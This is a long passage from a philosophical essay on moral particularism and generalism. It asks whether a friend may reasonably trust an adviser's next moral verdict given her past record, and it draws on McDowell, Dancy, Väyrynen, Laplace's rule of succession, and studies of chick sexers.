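This casts doubt on the claim that generalists add to the friend's reasoning, that Berta has grasped a pattern. If her twenty verdicts are too few to support a prediction about the next one, they may also be too few to show that she has grasped a pattern that covers it. McDowell's argument thus shows that generalists face the same gap as particularists. The argument is weaker against a generalist who offers the pattern only as the best explanation of her record. McDowell allows that a physiological mechanism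 could give us good scientific grounds for predicting someone's behaviour. He sets this aside because we expect the pupil not only to behave correctly but also to be struck by the next number as the right way to go on. The friend, however, only needs Berta's verdict to be correct.

McDowell makes a similar argument about teaching. Pupils see what to do in a few cases, hear some talk about why, and then manage new cases by themselves. He thinks that, given a common human nature and a shared way of life, this teaching sharpens their sense of which situations are alike. Many people conclude instead that the pupils must have extracted a universal formula, since they need remarkably little instruction. McDowell thinks his explanation is simpler, and that a formula would make the pupils' success harder to understand because they would have had to guess it from the same few examples.

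However, McDowell acknowledges that mathematics, unlike ethics, has no hard cases in which arguments run out and one person can only tell the other "You simply aren't seeing it". In ethics, people only partly share a way of life. The friend's confidence therefore has the weakest support in disputed cases, which are often the ones where people most want advice.

A shared way of life also doesn't explain why Berta is better than her neighbours, who share it. McDowell suggests an answer in his closing remarks, where he says that ethical reality is immensely difficult to see clearly, that selfish fantasy distorts our view of it, and that knowing this should make us humble. Perhaps Berta sees what others could see if their wishes did not get in the way. If so, the friend should be more wary of Berta's advice when Berta has a stake in the matter, for example if she would love to know the secret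 herself.

### What Dancy adds and what he declines to explain

Dancy's reliable judge, who "gets it right case by case", has a broad range of sensitivities. In the passage Leibowitz quotes, Dancy says they must enable her both to notice every relevant feature and to judge its relevance correctly. Berta has to notice that the secret is harming a third person and also see that this harm is a reason to speak. It might not be a reason if the third person knew everything and had asked the friend to stay silent.

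Dancy declines to say how the sensitivities work or why they should continue to work. He counts someone as having the right sensitivities if and only if she gets things right, so his account comes close to saying that Berta is reliable because she is reliable. Leibowitz suggests a more charitable reading of such formulas, in which "she gets it right" is a placeholder for a more specific explanation in each case. One person may know that an act is right because she sees that it is compassionate, and another may know that a donation is right because she sees that it is neither stingy nor extravagant. This makes the formula acceptable as a summary of past successes, but the friend still has no specific explanation for a case that Berta has not yet judged.

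Dancy recommends looking very closely at the case in hand, and not looking away from it to what one said about some other case. Onora O'Neill objected that without principles, moral knowledge could rest on nothing more than "mere, sheer perception". Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, regards this as a caricature, but thinks that particularists invite it when they speak of the authority of the present case. He compares their position to what Wilfrid Sellars called the Myth of the Given, the idea that raw experience could justify beliefs without any concepts we already have. We can see that a little girl is shy only because we already have a concept of shyness. Similarly, nobody could recognise a harm as a reason to speak just by looking at it.

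Smith's criticism makes particularism more useful to the friend. If good judgement came entirely from the case in front of Berta, her earlier successes would be irrelevant to the next case. But if she needs concepts and training that she acquired beforehand, she will still have them when she judges the next case.

Smith reports that by the time of *Ethics without Principles*, Dancy had stopped treating the ability as a kind of sensing and was calling it judgement. In Dancy's example, two architects have each designed a house and a block of flats, and we want to know whether the two houses are more alike than the two blocks. We learn from experience what the buildings are like, but even a full list of their similarities and differences would not answer the question, because some similarities matter more than others. Dancy says that there is no method for deciding which matter most, but that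 we can still know the answer. Similarly, a list of everything that counts for and against breaking a confidence would still leave Berta to judge whether she should break it.

If there is no method, it is unclear what makes one judgement better than another. Smith considers Gareth Evans's view that one thing looks more like a second than a third if it strikes people that way. On this view, a speaker is making a judgement, and not just voicing a reaction, only if she is prepared to withdraw it when she cannot get others to agree. Smith draws the moderate conclusion that moral judgements too must be subject to some authority outside the judge's own mind. On a stronger parallel, most people's reactions would settle what was right, and the friend could take a poll instead of relying on Berta.

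Smith also raises the possibility of general principles about how to judge well. Dancy says that good judges know which conditions help or hinder sound moral judgement, and perhaps someone could state that knowledge in general terms. Particularists could accept such principles (don't judge in anger, for example) because they would not specify which features make acts right.

### How far a skill carries into new terrain

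Leibowitz illustrates the idea of skill with an off-road motorcyclist who learned to ride on certain kinds of terrain. If she is skilled, she should have no difficulty on slightly different terrain. On unfamiliar terrain, we would expect her to ride better than unskilled riders, and perhaps to improve faster, but not necessarily to ride as well as she does on terrain she knows. In a radically different environment, she might need a new skill, which would take practice as well as time and information to acquire. Leibowitz thinks the same would be true of Wanda, the wise visitor to an alien culture, even if Wanda had all the facts.

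On this model, the friend can decide how far to extrapolate from Berta's record without appealing to a principle. The friend should trust her most about problems like those she learned from, somewhat less about unfamiliar ones, and very little about a way of life unlike any she has known. A generalist who thinks Berta has grasped only part of the moral pattern would give much the same advice, so it may be hard to tell from her record which account is correct.

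The comparison is weakest on how people acquire the skill. A rider who misjudges a slope falls off, and a rider on unfamiliar ground can usually feel the wheels slipping. Berta may get no such warning. If she gives bad advice and everyone involved accepts it, she may become more confident without becoming any better. So the comparison supports trusting her only if something in her experience has corrected her mistakes.

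Leibowitz admits that the skill account may seem underdeveloped. In *A defense of a particularist research program* he argues that we should judge particularism as a research programme, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's term for work in which researchers keep certain core commitments and try to solve the problems that arise. When Uranus did not move as Newton's laws predicted, some astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune where Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier then tried the same approach on Mercury and was convinced until his death that an unseen mass lay near the Sun, but there was none. Particularists may reasonably keep looking for a fuller account of moral skill, but the friend has to decide about the secret now and cannot rely on their finding one.

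### How Jane knows

Leibowitz thinks that moral knowledge looks more mysterious than it is partly because philosophers confuse two tasks. One is to explain how moral knowledge is possible at all, which he finds daunting. The other is to explain how someone knows a particular moral fact, for example how Jane knows that a certain act is right, and this is often easy. He draws a parallel with knowledge of other people's minds. It is notoriously difficult to explain how such knowledge is possible, but we can readily explain how John knows that Jim is distressed:

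- John knows that Jim has had disturbing news.
- John noticed that Jim is restless and out of focus.
- John is a very sensitive person.
- Bill, who is extremely reliable about such matters, told John.

Any of these would normally be a perfectly good answer to how John knows that Jim is distressed, although none of them guarantees that he is. We know of no exceptionless principle that would make any of them a guarantee. Perhaps Jim's distress depends on the state of his brain, but John needn't know anything about brains, and Jim's brain state would explain how John knows only in a very odd conversation.

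The explanations of Jane's knowledge are similar. She may know that the act is compassionate, have examined the situation carefully, or be a caring person. Or Berta, who is extremely reliable about such matters, may have told her. Only the first helps to explain why the act is right. Leibowitz still counts Berta's testimony as a complete explanation of Jane's knowledge, because we can fully explain how someone knows a fact without explaining the fact itself. For example, a passenger can know from the station announcer that a train is late even if neither of them knows why.

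One objection is that these answers satisfy listeners only because they silently fill in the missing principles. Leibowitz replies that listeners cannot be filling in exceptionless moral principles, because nobody currently knows any. This is a good reply, but they may be filling in something weaker, such as that compassionate acts are usually right.

He also concedes that the two cases differ. Jim's distress presumably causes his restlessness, so John is observing an effect of what he comes to know. It isn't clear that the rightness of an act causes anything. Berta can observe the features that make the act right, such as the harm it prevents, and this connects her with its rightness. But generalists wanted particularists to explain how she gets from those features to the right verdict.

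Leibowitz is also explaining knowledge that he assumes Jane already has. He denies that such an explanation must enable anyone to make predictions, quoting Michael Scriven's remark that "we have more data for explaining than we did for predicting". When we explain an event, we can assume that it happened, but the friend has to predict whether Berta's new advice is correct and cannot assume that it is. The useful part of Leibowitz's explanation is the description of Berta as extremely reliable, which he stipulates. He shows that Jane needs no principle to learn from a reliable adviser, but he doesn't show why an adviser who has been reliable should remain so. Chappell makes the broader complaint that generalists can account for predictability more easily than particularists can.

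### Whether experience can show that an act is right

Particularists also need to answer McKeever and Ridge's question of how anyone knows a contingent moral fact, such as that it would be right to break this confidence. We seem to learn from experience only that the secret is doing harm, not that the harm is a reason to tell.

Dancy answers that we know such facts a priori, meaning independently of evidence from experience, even though they are contingent. His example of the buildings suggests what he means. Experience provides the facts about the four buildings, but the judgement about which are more alike does not rest on experience in the same direct way. Leibowitz, like McKeever and Ridge, rejects this answer, but he suggests two others that a particularist could give.

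One possibility is that we have a priori knowledge of generalisations that allow exceptions, such as that keeping a promise normally helps to make an act right. Leibowitz compares these to "tigers have tails", which is true although some tigers have none. We could not deduce from such a generalisation that someone should keep a particular promise, but it might still help explain how we know that they should.

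Leibowitz's second suggestion uses supervenience. If an act is right, then the same act in a world exactly like this one must be right too, and perhaps statements of this kind supply the a priori element. Leibowitz admits that nobody could use such a statement to reach a verdict, but he answers that McKeever and Ridge are no better off, since they have not identified the principles that we are supposed to know. The comparison is not quite even, because generalists can at least hope to find a principle short enough to use, whereas no one will ever complete a description of the world. The first suggestion is therefore more promising, although it moves particularists closer to their opponents.

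The friend can leave this dispute unresolved. People learn from experience that a mathematician is reliable, even though she proves her theorems without experiments. They could learn the same about Berta, provided they had a way to tell which of her verdicts were correct.

### What good advice implies about moral theory

In *Moral advice and moral theory*, Leibowitz uses the existence of good advice as evidence about morality itself. His example is the advice to think before you act. More exactly, one should perform an act only if, after reflecting and deliberating about it, one does not believe that it is wrong. He imagines a physician whose patient, a 74-year-old man, has been severely depressed and has had thoughts of suicide since his wife died. She discovers that he may have prostate cancer and must decide whether to tell him now. She could do the first thing that comes into her head,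 or do something that she believes is wrong after thinking it over. Most of us would advise against both, and Leibowitz thinks that this is because we expect her to be more likely to act rightly if she thinks first. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Reasonably rational, sensitive and well-informed people are more likely to act rightly if they think before they act.
2. This would be a mystery unless the things they think about tended to track what makes acts right.
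3. They think about many different things. The physician may ask whether telling the patient would harm him, whether silence would violate his autonomy or her duty to be truthful, and whether the consequences would be bad.
4. Monists, who hold that a single property makes acts right, must explain why such different considerations should all track that property. They have not done so.
5. Pluralists, who recognise several basic moral properties, and particularists can say that the considerations typically matter in their own right.
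6. So the fact that this is good advice is a reason to prefer pluralism or particularism to monism.

Leibowitz's main target is utilitarianism, which holds that the only basic moral property of an act is that it maximises utility. He finds no conceptual connection between maximising utility and the physician's questions. He also doubts that experience could reveal one, because arguably we are never justified in believing that a particular act maximises utility. He makes an exception for a version of Ross's theory whose single principle is to maximise "prima facie rightness". Justice, honesty and the rest contribute to prima facie rightness by definition, which explains why thinking about them helps.

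The fourth premise is unfair to utilitarians. One of the physician's questions is about consequences, and harming the patient lowers utility unless the harm brings a greater benefit elsewhere. These considerations can be good evidence about utility without being conclusive. Truthfulness and autonomy are harder to connect to utility, though Leibowitz notes that Mill seems to have thought people learn from experience which factors indicate it. Whether Mill was justified in thinking this depends on how much we can know about the distant effects of our actions.

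Even if the argument succeeds, it gives no reason to prefer particularism to pluralism, and Leibowitz does not claim that it does. Pluralists think that each basic moral property, such as truthfulness, always counts on the same side, so the physician's questions are useful because they concern things that always matter. Particularists think the questions concern things that typically matter. Either view would explain why it helps to think, but pluralism also explains why what mattered in earlier cases will matter in the next one, while particularists still have to explain "typically". They may answer that careful thought is more valuable on their view, because the physician has to work out which considerations count in this case as well as how much. But this does not show that she is likely to succeed.

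### A landscape without structure

The demand for an account of "typically" is part of a broader objection. If any feature can count for an action, against it or not at all, depending on the case, then a promise seems no more closely connected with morality than the colour of someone's shoelaces. Critics argue that skill requires some structure to find one's way around, so particularism leaves no room for moral skill.

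In the doctoral thesis *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*, Tuck (2025) argues that the critics are asking for the wrong kind of structure. They assume that we need to know the overall shape of the moral landscape, meaning truths that hold across all cases. Tuck thinks nobody could have such knowledge and nobody needs it, because people only have to decide about the situations they are in. Each situation has a local shape, in which some reasons are central and others marginal, and we discover it by comparing the reasons with one another. Tuck does not explain further why anyone takes there to be reasons at all, and says that we just accept that there are. He does not think comparison with earlier cases can explain this, because it cannot account for how people knew anything before they had experienced many cases, or how they decide about entirely new ones.

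Tuck's judge weighs reasons and McDowell's does not, but neither needs a map of the whole moral domain. This is more plausible than it may sound, because a pair of scales can correctly compare any two parcels, even if they have nothing in common but weight. Twenty correct weighings are a good reason to trust the twenty-first. If Berta can compare reasons in this way, local structure is enough for the marked step.

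The scales, however, respond to a single quantity in a way we understand: the heavier parcel pulls its side down. Nobody has explained how the strength of a reason affects Berta's judgement. If she judges strength from the other features of the case, the generalist will ask what connects those features with strength, and why the connection should be the same next time. Tuck's reply defeats the claim that a skill needs a global moral structure to work on. But the friend still needs some assurance that Berta's way of comparing reasons will work as well on the next set of reasons as it did before.

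### Whether particularists should trust Berta

Particularists disagree about moral experts. Leibowitz treats Berta's word as a normal source of knowledge, and Dancy's short account concerns a person we can rely on. But McNaughton thinks particularism can justify some suspicion of moral experts, and holds that moral knowledge requires a "sensitive and detailed examination of each individual case" (quoted in Smith).

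Particularism could make people suspicious of claims to moral expertise. If morality consisted of principles, someone could master them and then advise on any case they covered, much as a tax adviser does. Without such principles, nobody can have that sort of expertise, and a person who claims authority because of a moral theory is claiming authority that does not exist. An adviser like Berta, who has heard only a summary, is also at a disadvantage because the friend knows the people involved, has seen more of the case, and may have left out the detail that matters.

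These are reasons to distrust some advisers and some ways of giving advice, but Berta could still be much better than most people at judging a case she has examined. She can learn some of what she has not seen by asking who else knows the secret, what exactly the friend promised, and whether the person who confided it could be persuaded to tell it. If she gives her verdict without asking anything, a particularist has good reason to discount it, even after twenty successes.

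## Moral generalisations that allow exceptions

Most people who think that lying is wrong also accept that some lies are not. Väyrynen's *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* discusses two examples. Players of the board game Diplomacy lie to one another constantly, and the game would be no fun if they didn't. Some people also think there is no reason not to lie to a death squad agent who is hunting for one's daughter. Several philosophers hold that "lying is wrong" can still be true, much as "ravens are black" is true although a few ravens are albino. Defeasible generalisations of this kind seem to suit Berta's friend, because the marked step leads only to the conclusion that her next verdict is probably correct, and a regularity with exceptions could support that.

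Philosophers disagree about how moral generalisations that allow exceptions work, which matters when we try to predict the verdict on a new case. Suppose a newcomer joins a card game in which everyone bluffs. Nobody has told him about the bluffing, and an experienced player lies to him about her hand. Does the fact that she lied count against what she did?

### Reasons that hold unless something defeats them

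Dancy denies that lying must always count against an action, but he allows that some features are reasons by default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains default status as an asymmetry: we need a further explanation when pain is not bad, but not when it is. If lying has the same status, we should start by assuming that the lie at the card table counts against the player, and then look for a defeater, something that stops it from counting, most obviously the game itself. We have to judge whether the game is enough when one player doesn't know the rules. Dancy cannot offer a complete list of defeaters, because such a list would turn the default into a rule.

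It is also unclear how anyone learns that lying has this status. Kuusela, in *A Particularist Account of Moral Principles*, responds to Rebecca Stangl, who argues that Dancy cannot explain it. One case may show that a lie mattered there, but default status concerns lies in general. Stangl considers Margaret Little's alternative, on which people who have judged many cases infer that certain non-moral features usually accompany certain moral ones. We rarely come across a stabbing that isn't cruel, so we may presume that the next one will be cruel. The friend would welcome this account, since trusting Berta because of her record is the same kind of inference. But Stangl thinks a single case is sometimes enough. Seeing one child badly bullied may change someone's mind about teasing that had looked harmless, and an inference from many cases does not explain that change.

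Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, each propose a further kind of generalisation. Cullity calls the fact that an act would be a lie a presumptive reason against it, meaning that it really does count against the act, and does not merely seem to at first sight, unless some further consideration undermines the reason. On his account, we should avoid deceiving people because we should respect their pursuit of their own ends. But a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim has an end that deserves no respect, so there is no reason not to deceive him about it. More generally, Cullity thinks a presumptive reason fails when it depends on an aim, a promise or a law that is contrary to something a good person cares about, such as not harming others.

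On this account, the lie to the newcomer does count against the player, because there is nothing wrong with wanting a pleasant evening of cards. But the experienced players' aims are just as innocent, so Cullity needs a different explanation of why they may lie to one another. He could say that they want a game of bluff, and that lying to them helps them get it. Applying his account takes skill in working out what people are trying to do and whether it is bad, especially since people with bad aims, such as murderers, seldom state them. Cullity thinks that some reasons always count the same way, though, so not everything depends on this skill. Making someone suffer for one's own enjoyment always counts against an action, even if the victim deserves to suffer.

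### Building the exceptions into the principle

Holton wants principles that can appear in logically valid arguments. Particularists point out that whatever principle we start from, we can imagine a further fact that would reverse the verdict. This is a problem because adding a premise can never make a valid argument invalid. If learning about the murderer overturns the conclusion that a lie was wrong, "this is a lie, and lies are wrong" cannot have entailed that conclusion in the first place. Holton therefore adds a clause to the principle and a matching premise. For lying, the argument becomes:

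1. This is a lie.
2. If something is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong.
3. That's it.
4. So this is wrong.

"That's it" means that no other true principle, together with the facts, supersedes the ones in the argument. If the lie is told to the murderer, premise 3 is false and the argument gives us no reason to accept its conclusion. Holton thinks other moral theories need a similar premise. Utilitarians, for example, cannot judge an action from a list of the pleasures and pains it causes unless the list is complete.

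The argument doesn't help us with the card game until we have decided whether the game supersedes the rule against lying. Holton accepts this. He thinks principles do little to help us discover what is right, but are important for justifying a verdict once we reach it. He also thinks we can never be certain that premise 3 is true, since there may be infinitely many facts and principles to consider. But the friend doesn't need certainty. If Holton is right, a good adviser is someone who is usually right about whether premise 3 is true, and Berta's past verdicts are evidence of how often she is.

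Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying always counts against an action in privileged conditions, and that when a lie does not count against it, some departure from those conditions explains why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this covers more than Holton's clause does, because the rule against lying loses its point in a game of deception without a rival principle having to supersede it. According to Lance and Little, Diplomacy players agreed to the game in circumstances where lying had its usual significance, and their agreement changes that significance. The newcomer made no such agreement, so on this view the lie fairly clearly counts against the player who told it.

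To use Lance and Little's account, we have to know which conditions are privileged and what difference each departure makes. They think we know this by understanding what lying is, and they don't explain it further. Väyrynen objects that we can understand what pain is without knowing the conditions in which it is bad. If Väyrynen is right, Lance and Little have described what Berta can do without explaining how she does it.

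### Knowing what is wrong with lying

Väyrynen's own proposal is meant to provide the explanation. He calls whatever explains why lying is a reason against an action the normative basis of that reason. His hedged principle about lying is that an action's being a lie is always a reason against it, provided that the lie has the property that makes lying objectionable. Lies that lack this property are the permissible exceptions.

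This may sound like the empty claim that lying is wrong except when it isn't. Väyrynen agrees that "unless something prevents it" would be useless as a hedge, because it doesn't help us recognise or explain an exception. He also rejects a list of exceptions, which would probably be too long to learn and would not explain why anything was on it. His principle has content once we combine it with a view about what is wrong with lying. In one of his two simple examples, lying is objectionable because it undermines the useful practice of trusting people's word. In the other, it is objectionable because the other person is owed the truth. Lies in Diplomacy can be excused on both views, since the players consented to them and may be no less trusting once the game is over. But the two views can have different implications for the newcomer. On the second view, he is still owed the truth because he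 never consented. On the first, if he laughs when he finds out and goes on trusting people as before, the lie has done no damage to the practice of trust.

On this account, the skill of spotting exceptions is the skill of tracking the normative basis, and it comes in degrees. Väyrynen describes someone who is sure that freedom of expression matters but can't say exactly why. This person may judge reliably that governments should not censor the press or restrict academic freedom, but be much less reliable about whether governments may ban Holocaust denial. A better grasp of why free expression matters would help them judge more cases correctly. Väyrynen concludes that practical wisdom doesn't require the complete set of exceptionless principles that McKeever and Ridge attribute to the wise.

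This is the most useful of these accounts for the friend, because it explains how Berta could recognise an exception of a kind she has never met. If she understands why people should keep confidences, she can see when that reason is missing. But this explanation works only if there is a single basis. Particularists are likely to say that different factors make different lies wrong. Väyrynen considers a similar objection, that some promises might bind us because breaking them would be irrational and others because the other person has a right to what we promised. He replies that there would then be two principles about promises, each with its own basis. This reply preserves the principles, but if every few cases required a new one, understanding the old cases would give Berta little help with the next.

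*Moral Principles are Not Moral Laws* objects more radically to the whole approach, arguing that moral principles are not generalisations of any kind. One reason it gives is that principles explain things that generalisations alone cannot. The friend could accept this, since a prediction about Berta requires a regularity, but the regularity need not explain anything.

### How often the generalisation has to hold

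Ravi Thakral argues that moral principles are generics, like "tigers have stripes". Generics differ greatly in how many exceptions they allow. "Mosquitoes have wings" has very few, whereas "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true even though most don't carry it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thakral uses this range to explain why some moral principles have more exceptions than others. "Stealing is wrong" may have many more exceptions than "pleasure is good". The principle that it is wrong to torture babies just for fun may have none, like the rule that bishops move diagonally in chess.

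If "lying is wrong" is a generic, it doesn't tell us how many lies are wrong. Someone who knew only this principle could not tell how likely the lie to the newcomer was to be wrong. Thakral therefore recommends caution in reasoning from principles to particular cases. We would have to learn from experience how common the exceptions are and which features usually accompany them.

Väyrynen reaches a similar conclusion about hedged principles. He imagines a world like that of the *Mad Max* films, in which most killings are in necessary self-defence. "Killing is wrong" would still be true there, and would help explain both why most killings were not wrong and why the rest were. We can imagine the same for lying in a police state where most people who ask questions are informers. Surviving such changes makes a principle better for explanation but worse for prediction, because it could remain true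 while an adviser who relied on it went from usually right to usually wrong.

### Rules that grow out of cases

In *The Snake and the Roundabout*, Kellogg (2016) thinks that particularism and generalism describe successive stages of one inquiry. He imagines an accident on an early English roundabout, before there were rules about who should give way. Ms Quickly, who is late for church, dashes in and is hit by a lorry. With no rule to settle who should pay, her barrister can mention her unblemished driving record and the lorry's cargo of scandalous literature. The other side can mention that she is rich and the driver is poor, or argue that with her experience she should have known better. At this stage almost any fact might count for either side, as particularists would expect.

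But as roundabouts and accidents become more common, cautious drivers start to wait before entering, courts increasingly ignore arguments about the parties' wealth and character, and the authorities eventually adopt a rule that vehicles already on the roundabout have right of way. From then on, it makes no difference that Ms Quickly was late for church. Kellogg says such reasons have been "retired". He contrasts this with Dancy's view that a defeated reason keeps its full force, and thinks Dancy overlooks the change by considering one person's dilemma at one time.

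We can see "lying is wrong" as a practice that has settled in this way, along with its exception for games of bluff. Whether players must explain the bluffing to a newcomer may be less settled, though a few quarrels might settle it. On Kellogg's account, then, we can make confident predictions about familiar problems but hardly any about new ones, and the skill is in recognising which kind we face.

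The account works better for traffic than for morality. Drivers need some rule about who gives way, and several rules would prevent accidents if everyone followed them. But a community can settle on a moral practice that is wrong, and stop considering reasons that should have counted. Kellogg's example of assisted suicide shows that established practice can need revising. When a court convicted the American doctor Jack Kevorkian of second-degree murder in 1999, the law recognised few of the medical and social considerations that people now discuss. If Berta's verdicts all concerned matters her neighbours regarded as settled, she may only have been reporting the local rule.

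### Whether "usually" is enough

The main attraction of these views is that an adviser seems to need only generalisations that usually hold to be reliable. Someone who predicts that the next tiger will have stripes will nearly always be right, even though a few tigers have none. Similarly, an adviser who knows that lies and broken promises are usually wrong will usually give correct advice about them.

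This reasoning requires exceptions to be uncommon, and none of these principles guarantees that they are. A summary of past harms could show how common exceptions have been, but as Väyrynen points out, it does not imply that it would be wrong to harm someone in future. The friend has to assume that future cases will be broadly like past ones. That is a much weaker assumption than that all right actions share a feature, and people make it whenever they learn from experience. So the intermediate views reduce what the marked step requires, but it still requires induction.

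Generalisations that allow exceptions also make Berta's record less impressive. Suppose that nine cases in ten are ordinary, and that an adviser always gives the ordinary answer, which is wrong in the rest. Her chance of getting twenty cases right in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, compared with one in a million for someone tossing a coin. Berta could therefore have a perfect record without being able to spot a single exception. Her friend would still be right to expect a correct answer nine times in ten, provided that the next case came from the same mix of cases.

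A moral generalisation that holds in most cases is probably less reliable in the cases people bring to an adviser. People rarely ask whether to tell a pointless lie. They ask when something seems to count against the usual answer, and then it helps little to know that the answer is usually right. If half of these cases are exceptions, an adviser who always gives the usual answer will do no better than tossing a coin.

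This objection is serious, but people don't ask for advice only about exceptions. Sometimes they know the usual answer but are afraid to act on it, or they hope to hear that their own lie is permissible. An adviser who reminds them that lying is wrong may be giving them what they need. The objection can also count in Berta's favour. If half of her twenty cases were exceptions, an adviser who always gave the ordinary answer would have got ten wrong. Berta's perfect record would then be good evidence that she can tell exceptions from ordinary cases.

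The friend's problem calls for that ability. The friend already knew that people should usually keep confidences and usually prevent harm to others, but neither generalisation determines which should take priority here. Berta advises breaking the confidence, so the friend has to rely on her judgement that this case is an exception. It therefore matters how often she has correctly advised someone to depart from a usual rule. If she has done so a dozen times, over different kinds of promises and secrets, the friend has good reason to listen to her now. If she told all twenty people to keep their word, her record is good evidence that she knows the rule but very weak evidence that she knows when to break it.

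## What a good track record supports: the expert, the pattern-detector and the wizard

Suppose the friend knows that all twenty of Berta's verdicts were correct, and that several of them rightly went against a usual rule. The friend still has to infer from those verdicts that her next one will be correct. Generalists think this inference is reasonable only if right actions share some feature that Berta has learned to detect. Particularists think Berta only has to be reliable, whether or not right actions share such a feature. We trust many other people because of their past success, sometimes without understanding how they achieve it, and comparing Berta with them can help settle who is right. But first we should work out how much anyone's twenty successes could support.

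### Twenty out of twenty

A coin-tosser has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of giving twenty correct verdicts in a row. If a million people gave advice by tossing coins, about one of them would have a perfect record, and a person who searched the whole million for the best adviser might pick that one. How much this matters depends on how common good judges are. Suppose that one adviser in a thousand is right 95 per cent of the time and the rest toss coins. Each good adviser has a 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, chance of a perfect record, so around 360 of the thousand good advisers in the million will have one, along with about one lucky coin-tosser. But if only one adviser in the million were good, a perfect record would be due to luck nearly three times in four. The friend presumably didn't find Berta by searching through a million strangers, and good moral judgement doesn't seem to be that rare,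 so luck is not a serious worry.

According to a rule given by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after s successes in n trials the probability of another success is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For twenty out of twenty, this is 21/22, or about 95 per cent. The rule assumes that Berta has some fixed chance p of being right in any case, and that before she gives any advice we regard every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of twenty correct verdicts is then the average of p^20 over all these values, which is 1/21, and the probability of twenty-one is the average of p^21, which is 1/22. Dividing the second by the first gives 21/22. By the same method, the probability that her next twenty verdicts will all be correct is 21/41, or only about 51 per cent. So her record supports taking her next piece of advice much more strongly than it supports following her unquestioningly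 for years.

The rule works only if the next case is relevantly like the past ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* quotes Laplace describing the theory of chance as a way of dealing with "events of the same kind". But the friend cannot work out by arithmetic whether the twenty-first case is of the same kind as the first twenty.

The 95 per cent given by Laplace's rule is an inductive probability, which depends on one's evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from physical probability, which depends on how things are. If a coin has either two heads or two tails and we don't know which, the inductive probability of heads is one half, but the physical probability is either 0 or 1. Similarly, Berta's character and the facts of the case may already determine whether she will get it right. A particularist can therefore accept the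 figure without supposing that morality has any statistical structure. The friend should also revise the figure on learning, for example, that Berta has a grudge against the person who confided the secret.

### The expert

When a physician has read many X-rays correctly, we have more evidence than the number of successes. We also know that disease changes tissue, that these changes affect the image, and that medical training teaches people to recognise the effects. Chess is even better understood, since its rules define winning and similar positions recur. This background knowledge gives us reason to expect the next X-ray or game to resemble earlier ones in the relevant ways.

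Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that we can trust moral advisers in much the same way. In one example, Anna wants to be polite but can't always tell whether her emails are rude, so she asks a friend. Two emails may look alike to Anna while one strikes her friend as clearly more polite. The friend is not just predicting whether the recipient will be offended, because people sometimes take offence unreasonably. Sliwa suggests that learning to apply a moral concept may be a lot like learning to read X-rays. People have to see a great many X-rays before they can tell the white blotches that indicate disease from those that mean nothing. Some people also get more practice. Someone who grew up with many siblings may be more sensitive to unfairness than an only child, though Sliwa adds that this isn't guaranteed.

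Sliwa's other reason for taking advice is that the adviser may have no stake in the matter, which requires no special skill. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are wealthier than hers, to pay more. They would otherwise have to pay the difference themselves or cut costs, so they have an interest in thinking it fair. A friend without that interest may judge better than they can, just as a physician may ask a colleague to look at the X-ray of someone she is close to. Berta may likewise have succeeded partly because the problems were not her own. That advantage doesn't depend on any hidden pattern in right actions, and she will have it again in the next case as long as she is not involved.

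The comparison with physicians is also weaker because we can explain how X-rays reveal disease without mentioning any radiologist's success, but nobody can yet explain in a similar way how the facts of a case reveal what is right. Cholbi, a philosopher who thinks moral expertise requires moral theory, would say a real expert has to supply that explanation. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, a moral expert must accept it and appeal to it when giving advice. By this standard Berta is no expert, however often she is right. The requirement makes sense for an ethics consultant who has to justify a recommendation to a hospital, but it makes less sense for the friend, who wants to know what to do. A principle can explain what success is even if successful people don't use it, as with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's rule about buying low and selling high.

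Berta can also resemble a physician in her qualities as a judge, even if we know much less about her subject. Cullity (1999), in *Virtue ethics, theory, and warrant*, describes good moral judges as people who are correct, and not by accident. They attend fully to everything morally relevant, aren't swayed by anything else, such as how attractive someone is, reason consistently, and are sympathetic and impartial. Cullity adds experience as an indicator of good judgement but not a part of it. People tend to mention failings of these kinds when they explain why their earlier moral opinions were mistaken. Good judges in other fields need similar qualities; a good judge of economic matters, for instance, has to attend to the relevant facts, reason consistently and have no vested interest. Cullity doesn't treat the list as a complete rule, since someone could have all these qualities and still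 give one consideration too much weight.

These qualities partly substitute for the physician's science, because they give the friend a reason to expect that whatever helped Berta judge well before will help her again. But a physician's qualities would be useless if X-rays had no connection with disease, and generalists will say that we still need to know what connects Berta's verdicts with what is right.

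### The pattern-detector

Philosophers who study knowledge often discuss chick sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey 2002) reports that chick sexers are extremely accurate but say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. One said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". This looks like knowledge that the knower can't give reasons for. A trained classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones, can be similar, because its users may have good evidence that it works without being able to say what it detects.

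Hatcheries kept careful records, which gave them excellent reason to trust the sexers. In the 1960s one hatchery paid its sexers a cent for each correct answer and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone who was right less than about 97 per cent of the time would have lost money. The hatchery could trust its sexers without a theory of how they did it, and if Berta is like them, the friend can trust her without one too.

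But the sexers were following a simple pattern. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part in each of several pictures. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead, which they found was rounded in males and flat or concave in females. They then showed novices 18 pictures, many of them of rare and difficult types, and the novices averaged 60.5 per cent correct. Half of them then spent about a minute reading instructions on where to look and what shape to look for, and averaged 84 per cent when tested again. The other half had no instructions and did slightly worse the second time. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, scored 72 per cent on the same pictures. After reading the instructions, the novices also tended to make mistakes on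 the same pictures as the professionals, which they had not done before.

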